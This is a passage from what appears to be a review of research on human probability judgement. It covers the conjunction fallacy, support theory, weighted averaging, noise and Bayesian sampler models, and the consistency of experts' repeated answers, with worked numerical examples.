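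The word "probable" may also cause confusion. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) point out that its dictionary meanings include others such as "plausible" and "credible". People normally assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that a strictly mathematical reading would make Linda's life story irrelevant, so participants sensibly choose a reading that makes it relevant.

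To test this, they gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person with limited German. Fifteen of the 18 violated the conjunction rule. The group produced 39 paraphrases, of which only 7 were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 violators gave no mathematical paraphrase. This is suggestive, but the students explained the word after they had ranked the statements, so those who had judged by resemblance might well have described "probability" in terms that fitted what they had done.

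Bets can test for the same error without using the word "probability". Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times, and offered $25 if a chosen sequence appeared. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence looks more like the output of a mostly green die, but it can't appear without the shorter one appearing too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one. Betting did reduce the error in the Linda problem, where 56% preferred to bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller rather than a bank teller, well below the usual rate.

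Answers to questions about percentages are also hard for Hertwig and Gigerenzer to explain, because they count "percentage" among the mathematical meanings of probability. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of these students, 65% gave a higher percentage for the second question. But both sides agree that errors become much less common when people estimate absolute frequencies. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think this is because "frequency" has fewer meanings, while Tversky and Kahneman think that such questions help people notice that one group contains the other.

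A third dispute is about what people take "and" to mean. In "Tom invited friends and colleagues", it joins two groups instead of picking out the people who belong to both. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) argue in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* that such readings could explain apparent fallacies. But in 1980 Tversky and Kahneman had asked people about the tennis player Björn Borg, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the Wimbledon final than to lose the first set. They then showed 56 other students possible set-by-set results and asked which fitted each statement. Almost all marked the combined statement as true only when Borg lost the first set and won the match.

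In *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) checked how people understood "and" using the same procedure as Hertwig, Benz and Krauss, but got results that contradicted theirs. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson offered bets with a reminder that both events had to happen for the bet to pay, and people still often violated the conjunction rule.

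Misreading therefore explains part of the effect, and the original rates of 80% to 90% were probably too high. Tentori's review concludes that a suitable, carefully worded scenario can still produce the fallacy in more than half of judgements. When an analyst asks an engineer for numerical probabilities, the ambiguity of "probable" is less of a problem. A greater risk is that the engineer will read "pump failure" as "pump failure alone", especially straight after a question about pump failure with a power cut.

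### How much support a description brings to mind

Resemblance has less to say about a list of diagnoses whose probabilities total 137%. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

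P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that "unpacking" a description, by listing some or all of the possibilities it covers, generally increases its support and never reduces it. When a person judges each part separately, the parts' total support is at least as great as that of the unpacked description.

Suppose firms A, B and C are bidding for a contract, and each has a support of 30 when someone names it. "A firm other than A wins" covers B and C without naming them, so it has a support of only 40, while "B or C wins" has the full 60.

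| Judgement | Support for | Support against | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins, rather than another firm | 30 | 40 | 0.43 |
| Another firm wins, rather than A | 40 | 30 | 0.57 |
| B or C wins, rather than A | 60 | 30 | 0.67 |

Naming B and C raises the probability that A loses from 0.57 to 0.67, although the bids have not changed. If the analyst asks about each firm separately, each gets a probability of 0.43, and the three sum to 1.29. But the probabilities of "A wins" and "another firm wins" still sum to 1, because the two fractions have the same denominator.

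This pattern combines subadditivity, in which the probabilities given to the parts sum to more than the probability given to the whole, with coherent answers for complements. Redelmeier and colleagues tested for this combination with their heart-attack patient. The totals were 164% for four outcomes and 99% for two (95% confidence interval 94% to 104%), and both fit the theory.

Redelmeier and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why naming a possibility adds support. The longer list of diagnoses may have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked. In the heart-attack study, the cardiac specialists already knew that a patient might live between one and ten years, so the researchers attribute the effect to the question drawing attention to one period and leaving the rest vague.

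Later experiments contradicted the assumption that unpacking never reduces support. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old, hated some types of pets. Some students saw a version that named a typical example of a pet she might hate ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), and others saw one with an untypical example ("horses or some other types of pets").

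The average judgement was 56.2 with no example, 57.3 with a typical example and 44.6 with an untypical one. According to support theory, the last figure should have been at least as high as the first. Other students studied a list of words that included the example before they answered the plain question, and their averages were about 55 whichever example they had seen. Having horses in mind was therefore not enough to lower the judgement unless the question itself mentioned them. The experiment used only eight questions, and the researchers dropped one because its examples did not differ in typicality as planned, so the size of the effect could easily depend on the choice of questions.

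Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern. They suggest that people interpret a category narrowly, as its typical members. Someone who is asked about death from "a disease" presumably thinks of the major killers already, so naming one of them adds nothing. But "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" directs attention to less typical causes in place of stronger ones, so the judged probability falls. Naming an atypical example with unusually strong support should instead raise the judged probability, and they found this too.

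The choice of examples also affects probability judgements. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report four experiments with 1,115 participants, who gave events higher probabilities when the examples listed were varied than when they were similar. One question asked about the chance that an Italian businessman would travel to a European city, with either varied examples (Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki) or similar ones (Warsaw, Budapest, Prague). In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, particularly when the details were already easy to think of. They argue that people find a longer description harder to take in and treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

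Most of these contrary results concern a single probability for a longer description, so they don't undermine the finding that separate probabilities for three or more exclusive outcomes tend to have too high a total. An analyst who sums an expert's probabilities for individual causes of failure should therefore expect the total to be too high. If the analyst instead asks for one probability of failure in general and adds "such as corrosion or operator error" to the question, the answer may rise or fall.

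### Averaging instead of multiplying

An expert who has already settled on a probability for each of two events still has to combine them. For independent events the right method is multiplication, but many people seem to take an average that leans towards the smaller number. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a version called the configural weighted average:

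P(A and B) = β × (smaller probability) + (1 − β) × (larger probability)

The weight β lies between 0.5 and 1. "Configural" means a number's weight depends on whether it is the smaller or larger of the pair.

Suppose 50% of the marbles in one box and 80% in another are black. The probability of drawing a black marble from both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. With a weight β of 0.8 on the smaller probability, the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. This is a conjunction fallacy because 0.56 is more than 0.5, the probability of drawing a black marble from the first box alone. Whenever the two probabilities differ and β is below 1, the weighted average is greater than the smaller probability, so the rule produces the fallacy.

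Nilsson and colleagues had 29 students in Basel learn the contents of five boxes by watching draws. The students then estimated the chances of single draws and of pairs. The researchers put each student's estimates for single draws into both rules and compared the results with the student's estimates for pairs. They fixed β at 0.8 in advance, so the average had no advantage from being fitted to the data. They also left out students whose answers to the same questions on two occasions were not significantly correlated.

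| Condition | Typical error of average | Typical error of product | Students whom the average fitted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, round 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 14 of 19 |
| First experiment, round 2 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 13 of 21 |
| Second experiment, from memory | 0.18 | 0.25 | 18 of 21 |
| Second experiment, own estimates on screen | 0.16 | 0.16 | 10 of 20 |

The average did better overall, but an error of 0.16 or more is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and neither rule describes everyone. The average's advantage disappeared when students could see their single estimates while they judged the pairs. This fits the idea that people average because multiplying is too demanding while also holding the numbers in memory.

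The students who used the screen differed widely. In the last round, six of the 20 committed the fallacy in more than 90% of trials. They were also the most consistent, with an average correlation of 0.92 between their answers in the last two rounds. Random noise, the main rival explanation, can't easily account for these six students giving much the same wrong answers twice.

Averaging is a less convincing explanation when the events form a story. An average can never exceed the larger of its two components, but Tversky and Kahneman found judgements that did. They described a student runner, Peter, whose best time for the mile was 4:06. Of 96 students, 48% thought he was more likely to run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish in under 4 minutes than to do either one. Averaging also doesn't easily explain why errors fell when Mr F.'s age was replaced with Mr G.'s, because the two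 numbers to be averaged stayed the same.

Tentori's review describes a more direct test. Participants were told that O. has a degree in violin performance, then asked which of three statements was most probable: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Most people think O. is more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, so averaging predicts more errors with the umbrella. But 83% of the fallacious answers were the one with music lessons. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79% were the one with "can ski" rather than "has a driving licence".

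Tentori argues that the error depends on how much the evidence raises the probability of the added detail. A violin degree makes it much more likely that someone gives music lessons, but hardly changes the chance that they own an umbrella. Because this increase can be measured, the account also answers an old complaint that representativeness is too vague to predict when errors will occur. The account doesn't explain the errors with marbles, where a draw from one box is no evidence about the other. Tversky and Kahneman themselves accepted that averaging may cause some errors, particularly when people have the component probabilities as numbers. People probably use more than one method, depending on whether they have a story or a pair of numbers.

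### Where the predictions differ

| | Resemblance | Support theory | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" compared with A | Higher if B improves the match or supplies a cause | Can be higher, but the formula does not say when | Higher if A is the less probable of the two |
| Three or more exclusive outcomes, judged separately | No fixed total; typical outcomes get too much | Total of 1 or more | No prediction |
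| An event and its complement | No fixed total | Total of exactly 1 | No prediction |

Support theory allows the conjunction fallacy because "bank teller" can have less support than one of the cases it covers. Its formula also implies that the judged probabilities of several outcomes sum to at least 1. "Some other outcome" never has more support than the alternatives have in total when a person judges each one separately, so each outcome's judged probability is at least its proportionate share of the total support, and those shares sum to 1.

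The weighted average is a rule for "and", so it predicts nothing about lists or complements without a further assumption. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggest that when people judge by similarity, they may average the support for the items in a list instead of adding it. They cite a study in which "Linda is a journalist or a realtor" received less support than "Linda is a journalist", which averaging would predict and adding could not produce.

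The most exact test of support theory is whether the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its complement sum to 1, and the results are mixed. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that some pairs summed to more than 1 and others to less. They revised the theory's formula so that it no longer treats the hypothesis in the question and its alternative equally.

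Even when an expert's probabilities for two complementary hypotheses add up to 1, the method of asking may be part of the reason. According to *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, people who are asked for a number from 0 to 100 are in effect dividing 100 points between the two hypotheses, which draws their attention to an alternative they might otherwise have neglected. An expert who gives 30% for a failure and 70% for no failure may therefore have considered both possibilities equally only because the scale prompted it.

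## Can random noise produce systematic incoherence?

Explanations based on resemblance, support and averaging all assume that people judge probability without following its rules. People might instead follow the rules but make random errors. This explanation has to account for why most people who misjudge Linda err in the same direction, since random errors might be expected to average out.

Noise in the process of judging can bias the answers. Random errors average out only if they raise and lower an answer by equal amounts, and on a scale that stops at 0 and 1 they often can't. Someone whose underlying probability is 0 can only err upwards. The effect is milder further from the ends, but it is still there. Suppose the underlying probability is 0.95 and the error in log-odds is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The two possible answers are 0.98 and 0.87, which average about 0.93. Asking the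 question afresh a thousand times would give a very precise average, but it would still be about 0.93 rather than 0.95.

### Counting remembered cases with errors

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed the best-known model of this kind, which psychologists now call "probability theory plus noise". In this model, a person estimates the probability of rain by recalling past days, counting the wet ones and dividing by the total. For each day, they have a small probability d of misreading it, counting a wet day as dry or a dry day as wet.

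Suppose they remember m days, of which T were wet. On average they count T(1 − d) of the wet days correctly and add (m − T)d dry days by mistake. Dividing by m, and writing P for the true proportion T/m, gives:

average judgement = P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

If the chance of misreading each day is d = 0.1 and 20 out of 100 days were wet, the person counts, on average, 18 of the wet days and 8 of the 80 dry ones as wet, so the average judgement is 0.26 instead of 0.20. There are more dry days to misread than wet ones, so the errors add more days to the count than they remove. At P = 0.5 the two kinds of error cancel out, and above 0.5 they lower the average judgement. The errors therefore move average judgements towards 0.5, a pattern that psychologists call conservatism.

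The same calculation for three outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility produces subadditivity.

| Underlying probability | Cases counted correctly | Cases added by mistake | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Total: 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

For n mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, the average total is 1 + (n − 2)d, where d is the noise rate. With d still at 0.1, the probabilities of six causes of failure would sum to 1.40 on average. With two outcomes the average total is 1, because noise lowers one estimate by as much as it raises the other. For example, underlying probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.74 and 0.26 on average. Support theory also predicts a total of 1 for two outcomes and more than 1 for larger sets, but attributes the excess to how the outcomes are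 described.

The formula also implies that an average judgement cannot be lower than d or higher than 1 − d. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart-attack patient to physicians in Tel Aviv, and the physicians' average judgements for four outcomes summed to 164%. That total would require d = 0.32, so no average could be below 32%, but the average for dying in hospital was 14%. If d is at most 0.14, the total can be at most 128%, which is below the confidence interval of 134% to 194% for the observed total. Noise of this kind therefore probably doesn't account for the whole excess over 100%, although the 14% is itself uncertain because only about 13 physicians judged each outcome.

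The conjunction fallacy arises differently, from variation in individual judgements. The average judgement of "A and B" in this model never exceeds the average for A, because the same noise affects both. But the number of misread cases changes from one occasion to the next, so when the two averages are close, the order of the individual judgements often flips. Suppose a person has 100 remembered cases, with d = 0.1 and underlying probabilities of 0.05 for A and 0.04 for "A and B". The averages are 0.14 and 0.132, and "A and B" comes out higher on nearly two occasions in five. With underlying probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the averages are 0.34 and 0.18, and the order almost never flips.

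The fallacy should therefore be most common when A is improbable, B is probable, and A seldom happens without B. Costello and Watts cite several experiments that found this pattern. They also found it for the disjunction fallacy, which is judging "A or B" to be less probable than B alone.

The noise account doesn't involve resemblance, and some evidence suggests that the fallacy doesn't require it. In 1991 Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that the fallacy was still frequent when they asked people about imaginary aliens, for whom nobody has a stereotype. It was also frequent when a question joined statements about two separate people, such as Linda being a feminist and someone else having some other job, a combination that no single person can resemble. However, these results fit the averaging account equally well, because it too depends only on the probabilities.

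### Sums in which the errors should cancel

A more distinctive prediction is that noise should preserve, on average, an identity linking four judgements. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, because adding P(A) to P(B) counts the overlap twice. If noise affects all four judgements equally, each one averages (1 − 2d) times its underlying value, plus d. The d terms cancel because two judgements are added and two are subtracted, so the total is still zero.

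For example, suppose the probability of rain is 0.3, wind 0.5, both 0.2 and at least one of them 0.6. With d = 0.1, the average judgements are 0.34, 0.50, 0.26 and 0.58. Three of the four are biased, but 0.34 + 0.50 − 0.26 − 0.58 = 0.

Costello and Watts first tested this on data from an earlier experiment, which had asked 83 people about the weather on a randomly selected day in Ireland, using 12 pairs of conditions such as "cloudy" and "cold". About half gave probabilities, and the rest estimated how many days out of 100 would have that weather. The participants committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases and the disjunction fallacy in 51%. Yet across 996 sets of four judgements, the expression averaged only 0.66 on a scale where 100 is certainty. Its average was no further from zero for people who committed many fallacies than for people who committed few.

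A second experiment, with 66 computer science students in Dublin after exclusions, added questions such as "cold and not windy". These let Costello and Watts test expressions in which the additions and subtractions don't balance. Under probability theory, every expression in the table below equals zero. The noise model also predicts zero for the first two, but it predicts d for the next four and 2d for the last two.

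| Label | Expression | Prediction | Average result (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | −3.90 |
| Y | P(A) + P(B, not A) − P(B) − P(A, not B) | 0 | 3.82 |
| Z1 | P(A) + P(B, not A) − P(A or B) | d | 25.37 |
| Z2 | P(B) + P(A, not B) − P(A or B) | d | 22.51 |
| Z3 | P(A, not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | d | 26.50 |
| Z4 | P(B, not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | d | 26.23 |
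| Z5 | P(A, not B) + P(B, not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d | 48.74 |
| Z6 | P(A, not B) + P(B, not A) + 2P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2d | 52.72 |

The informative findings are that X and Y are small and that the expressions with one unit of bias are far above zero. The four one-unit expressions average about 25. Those with two units average about 51, but this doubling follows from arithmetic, because Z5 is Z2 + Z4 and Z6 is Z3 + Z4. The one-unit expressions differ from one another only by X, by Y or by some combination of the two, so they must be close together if X and Y are close to zero, whatever theory is right.

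X and Y each missed zero by almost 4 points, in opposite directions, and Costello and Watts pooled them to get their reported average of −0.01. The published averages are also inconsistent, because Z4 − Z3 is the same expression as Y, so Y should average 26.23 − 26.50 = −0.27 instead of 3.82. At least one of these averages must be wrong or come from a different set of answers. If the problem is in the average for Y, the pooled average is about −2, which is still small compared with a bias of 25 but makes the match with the theory less exact than it appears.

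A noise rate of 0.25 is also high. It means people misread one in four remembered cases, and their average probability estimate never falls below 25%, even for very rare events.

Costello and Watts used the unbalanced expressions to estimate a separate noise rate for each student. Students with higher estimates committed more conjunction fallacies (a correlation of 0.57) and more disjunction fallacies (0.43). Part of that relationship comes from how the noise rate is estimated, because a student who gives "A and B" too high a probability raises Z3 and Z4 and is also more likely to commit the conjunction fallacy. In Nilsson and colleagues' experiment with boxes of marbles, by contrast, the six students who committed the fallacy almost every time were also the most consistent.

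### The exchange of 2016 and the high fallacy rates

Costello and Watts concluded that people's judgements follow probability theory once the noise cancels out, and that rules of thumb could produce this cancellation only if they embodied the theory. *Psychological Review* published their paper in 2014 and two critical comments on it in 2016.

In one comment, Nilsson, Juslin and Winman showed that weighted averaging, a rule of thumb, can produce the same result. The average for "A and B" gives weight β to the smaller probability, and the average for "A or B" gives it to the larger. If β is the same in both, the two answers always sum to P(A) + P(B), so the expression is zero. With marble probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 and β = 0.8, the judgements are 0.56 for "and" and 0.74 for "or", and 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.56 − 0.74 = 0. Someone who averages this way isn't using the rules of probability, so a mean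 near zero can't show that people follow them.

The noise model had a more obvious difficulty with the Linda problem, where more than 80% of people commit the fallacy. Noise alone can't produce a rate above 50%, which occurs when A and "A and B" have the same underlying probability and each is equally likely to be judged higher. Costello and Watts at first replied that the highest rates were artificial and that better-controlled experiments gave 10% to 50%. However, Tentori's review reports rates above 50% for some carefully worded scenarios.

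Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, accepted that some rates really are above 50% and changed the model. Deciding whether a remembered case fits "A and B" takes two decisions instead of one, so they gave conjunctions and disjunctions a higher noise rate, d + Δd. More noise pulls an improbable conjunction further towards 0.5, and its average can then overtake the average for A. This happens when:

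Δd × [1 − 2P(A and B)] > (1 − 2d) × [P(A) − P(A and B)]

In the earlier example, with underlying probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04, setting Δd to 0.05 raises the average judgement of "A and B" from 0.132 to 0.178, while A stays at 0.14. With 100 remembered cases, the fallacy then occurs about three times in four. The change also helps explain the 58% error rate on the question about Mr F.'s heart attack and age. Heart attacks are more common in older men, so the combination is nearly as probable as the heart attack alone. When the man over 55 is the unrelated Mr G., the combination is less probable and the model predicts fewer errors, as Tversky and Kahneman found.

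Some independent evidence suggests that conjunctions are noisier. In two experiments that Jiaying Zhao, Anuj Shah and Daniel Osherson published in 2009, people looked at sets of 20 coloured shapes and estimated the proportion that were, for example, square, or red and square. The typical error was 0.08 for combinations and 0.03 for single features, and estimates for combinations generally varied more from person to person. The noise model fitted best with d = 0.05 and Δd = 0.04. But when the true proportion of a combination was 0.4, the average estimates were 0.50 and 0.51, while the fitted model gives 0.42. Noise pulls average judgements towards 0.5 but not past it, so no amount of noise could explain an average above 0.5.

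Costello and Watts then simulated results that John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon had published in 1996 for ten scenarios, including Linda's. The simulated fallacy rates correlated at 0.95 with the real ones and differed from them by an average of 3.9 percentage points. However, the program searched for a suitable underlying probability for each conjunction separately, so the close match is partly a result of fitting.

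The sizes of the judgements are a better test. The table below compares averages of Fisk and Pidgeon's figures with the results of the noise simulation and of a weighted average with β = 0.8, the value in the marble experiment. The fallacy rate is the share of people who ranked the conjunction above exactly one of its two components.

| Components of the conjunction | Real fallacy rate | Simulated fallacy rate | Real judgement of "A and B" | Noise simulation | Weighted average |
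|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 37% | 32% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| One likely, one unlikely | 61% | 57% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Both unlikely | 30% | 31% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

When a likely event is joined to an unlikely one, as in the Linda problem, the noise simulation predicts about the right number of errors, but it predicts errors that are much too small. In one scenario the components averaged 0.84 and 0.21, and people gave the conjunction 0.42, twice the lower figure. The simulation predicted 0.22. The weighted average does much better here but worse when both events are unlikely. It also implies that at least half of judgements should be fallacies whenever the two probabilities differ, but the rate for one such pair was under 7%. Since neither model fits the whole set, perhaps people average when one component stands out as likely and do something closer to counting when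 neither does.

Adding extra noise for "and" and "or" also changed the model's prediction that the noise in X would cancel. X should now average 2Δd × [P(A) + P(B) − 1], which is slightly negative for pairs of unlikely events and slightly positive for pairs of likely ones. The weighted average with equal weights predicts zero for every pair. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, whose own model appears below, report that X deviated from zero in the way the noise model predicts, which favours noise over averaging.

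In the second comment, *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, Crupi and Tentori (2016) accept that noise could matter but argue that it would not make people's judgements rational, because a judgement that noise pushes consistently in one direction is still systematically biased. This seems right, and the bias matters more to an analyst than whether the underlying process deserves to be called rational. An analyst who receives 0.26 when the expert's memories support 0.20 has to deal with the difference either way.

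Critics also question whether noise explains the conjunction fallacy, mainly because of how people rank probabilities. Tentori's review gives the example of O., a violinist. If O. is more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, that should remain true if O. is also a mountaineer. Yet people who commit the fallacy usually choose the mountaineer who gives music lessons over the mountaineer who owns an umbrella. A model that simply pulls every judgement towards 0.5 can shrink the gap between two probabilities but can't reverse their order on average.

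Costello and Watts replied that their model can reproduce such reversals with suitable parameters. The model allows them because its rule for conditional probabilities is more complicated. Mountaineers are rare, so many of the people someone counts as mountaineers have been misclassified, and the judged share of umbrella owners among them partly reflects umbrella ownership in general. But the reply works only if people have an underlying belief that mountaineering violinists are more likely to give music lessons than to own an umbrella, which is hard to believe. Other studies also count against it, because they found fewer fallacies rather than more when one component gave stronger support to the other.

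### A cautious prior in place of noise

Conservative judgements can also be a sensible response to having little evidence. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suppose that people judge probabilities by recalling or imagining a few cases. In their example, players at a fairground throw balls at a coconut. Someone who recalls only one throw, which hit, would be unwise to conclude that every throw hits.

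In the model, people correct for small samples by starting with a second-order distribution, which here describes how plausible each possible probability is before they think of any cases. The distribution is symmetrical about 0.5, and a number β sets its shape. If x of the N cases that come to mind fit the description, the judgement is the average of the updated distribution:

judgement = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

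This is the same as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the sample. With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives "hit" a probability of 2/3. If the ball also knocked the coconut down, "hit and knocked down" gets 2/3 and "hit but not knocked down" gets 1/3. These last two should add up to the probability of "hit", but they add up to 1, so the judgements are incoherent even though all three come from the same throw.

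On average, x equals N times the underlying probability P, so the average judgement is:

[N / (N + 2β)] × P + β / (N + 2β)

If d = β/(N + 2β), then 1 − 2d = N/(N + 2β), and the formula becomes (1 − 2d)P + d, the average in the noise model. With β = 1 and N = 8, d is 0.1. An event with an underlying probability of 0.2 then yields 1.6 successes on average, so the average estimate is (1.6 + 1)/10 = 0.26, as before. If people also bring fewer cases to mind for conjunctions and disjunctions, because these take more effort to check, the averages change in the same way as they do with Δd. The two models therefore predict the same averages for every expression in the Dublin experiment.

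The two models explain the same averages differently. In one, the pull towards 0.5 is a fault of memory, and in the other it is a correction that makes estimates from small samples more accurate if β suits the events in question. The correction is not fully rational, though, because people who apply the same starting distribution to "A", "A and B" and "A and not B" hold inconsistent beliefs before they have considered any cases. Zhu and colleagues describe a starting distribution over all the combinations that would avoid this, but judgements based on it would be coherent on average, unlike people's. They suggest that using the same starting distribution for every question is simpler, because it is often unclear whether an event is simple or compound.

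Small samples also allow too few different judgements. The noise rate of 0.25 in Dublin corresponds to only two mental cases if β is 1, and fewer if β is lower. Two cases allow only judgements of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, whereas people give a much wider range of answers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty and suggest that people add further noise when they turn a sample into a number.

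### Telling the two models apart

The models differ on how people judge conditional probabilities. In the noise model, a person judging how likely ice is on a frosty day counts the frosty days, then counts how many of those were icy, and can make mistakes about both frost and ice. In the Bayesian sampler, the person thinks only of frosty days and then judges ice as they would any other event.

Suppose that out of 100 days, 10 are frosty, 10 are icy and 8 are both, so the probability of ice given frost is 0.8. With d = 0.1, the sampler's average judgement is 0.74. The noise model's average is about 0.43, because the person correctly recognises 9 of the 10 frosty days but also counts 9 of the 90 other days as frosty, and hardly any of those were icy.

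Zhu and colleagues used these differences to find expressions for which the models predict different values. One comes from the rule of total probability, P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not-B)P(not-B) − P(A) = 0. The noise model predicts that the left side averages exactly zero, because the same misread cases enter every term and cancel. For events that tend to occur together, the sampler predicts a positive value if they are rare and a negative value if they are common. With the figures for ice and frost above, it predicts about +0.05.

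In their first experiment, 59 students at the University of Warwick were asked about English weather that was "icy" and "frosty", or "normal" and "typical". Each student answered 20 questions about each pair, three times. The researchers tested four expressions for each pair, and seven of the eight averages differed from zero in the direction that the sampler predicted. They also fitted both models to each student's average answers. The sampler fitted best for 40 students, the noise model for 18, and simple proportions with no correction for one.

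"Icy" and "frosty" are nearly synonyms, so students might have read "icy or frosty" as two names for the same weather. Leaving out all the questions with "or" made little difference to the result, and the four expressions don't use those questions.

The other experiment, with 84 students, paired "cold" with "rainy" and "windy" with "cloudy", which are less closely related. The expressions were close to zero, which both models allow. The sampler fitted the averages of 52 students better, and the noise model fitted those of the other 32 better. The students had also judged "warm" and "snowy", but the researchers left that pair out of the analysis because the two conditions are strongly related. This is unfortunate because the models differ most over strongly related events.

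Individual answers distinguished the two models less clearly than averages did. When Zhu and colleagues assumed that people bring at most 17 cases to mind, the sampler described the spread of answers better than the noise model in both experiments. When they allowed larger samples, the models did equally well in the first experiment, and the noise model did better for most students in the second. Rounding may be partly responsible, because people who always round to the nearest 5 or 10 look more consistent than they are.

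The experiments are good evidence that people judge conditional probabilities directly, but they don't show whether the pull towards 0.5 comes from misreading or from caution. Zhu and colleagues point out that a noise model could also start from the frosty days alone, and would then have the same averages as the sampler. Answers of 0 or 1 might distinguish misreading from caution, because someone who misreads cases will still occasionally give them, whereas the cautious correction never does.

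Both models also leave some effects of wording unexplained. They predict that separate judgements of several outcomes will add up to too much, but not that people will judge a child less likely to hate some types of pets when the question mentions horses. Zhu and colleagues think such effects depend on where people begin their mental search for cases. A question that names an untypical example starts them among cases that are hard to find, so they find fewer that fit. This explanation is plausible, but it adds a mechanism to the simple formula.

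All these experiments questioned students or other members of the public, mostly about everyday weather. An expert may have far more cases to draw on, which would mean a lower d in either model. But an expert judging something that has never happened has no remembered cases to count. The best-fitting noise rate was 0.05 for coloured shapes and about 0.25 for Irish weather, so an analyst can't apply a value from one task to another.

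### Quantum probability

In 2011, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues proposed a different approach, in which human judgement follows the probability rules of quantum theory instead of the ordinary ones. The proposal doesn't require quantum processes in the brain. In their model, considering one question can change a person's state of mind before they reach the next. When it does, the two questions are "incompatible", and the answers depend on the order in which the person considers them. The ordinary rules of probability still apply to compatible questions.

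According to the quantum probability account, the conjunction fallacy can arise if someone first thinks about Linda as a feminist and then, from that point of view, finds it easier to imagine her as a bank teller. Tentori and Crupi object in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy* (2013) that existing findings either contradict this account or give it only limited support.

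Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018), in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, ran four experiments to compare the quantum and noise models. The quantum model predicts that people's judgements will satisfy certain rules of ordinary probability, including the rule that P(A and B) + P(A and not-B) = P(A). The noise model predicts that the left side will be too large, because it contains two noisy judgements and the right side only one. The judgements broke the rules in the way the noise model predicted. The Bayesian sampler makes the same average predictions for these judgements, so the result supports it as much as the noise model.

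The quantum model can explain why the order of questions affects people's answers, while the simple noise model and the simple sampler cannot. But people who reuse the cases they recalled for one question when answering the next would also give answers that depend on the order, so a sampling model that includes this reuse may explain the effect too.

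## Can repeated questioning separate noise from stable inconsistency?

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler both imply that a person's answers change between occasions, but a single set of answers can't show whether they do. The forecaster who gave 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 for the two rainy days might say 0.3 instead of 0.2 tomorrow, which would almost remove the conflict, or might say 0.2 every time. Averaging several answers would help only if they vary.

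Repeating a question soon after the first answer tends to make noise look too small and stable inconsistency too large, because people remember what they said. Suppose the forecaster's fresh answers for both days would scatter around the coherent value of 0.32, but the first happened to be 0.2. If the forecaster remembers 0.2 and repeats it, a chance error looks like a stable inconsistency. Waiting several weeks weakens the memory but also gives the expert time to learn something and change their mind.

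### How much experts' answers change

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1998 study in which Skånér, Strender and Bring asked 27 general practitioners to judge the probability of heart failure from written descriptions of patients. Five of the 45 cases appeared twice. A doctor's two answers differed by at most 10 percentage points in 62% of the comparisons, by 11 to 20 points in 25%, and by more than 20 points in 13%.

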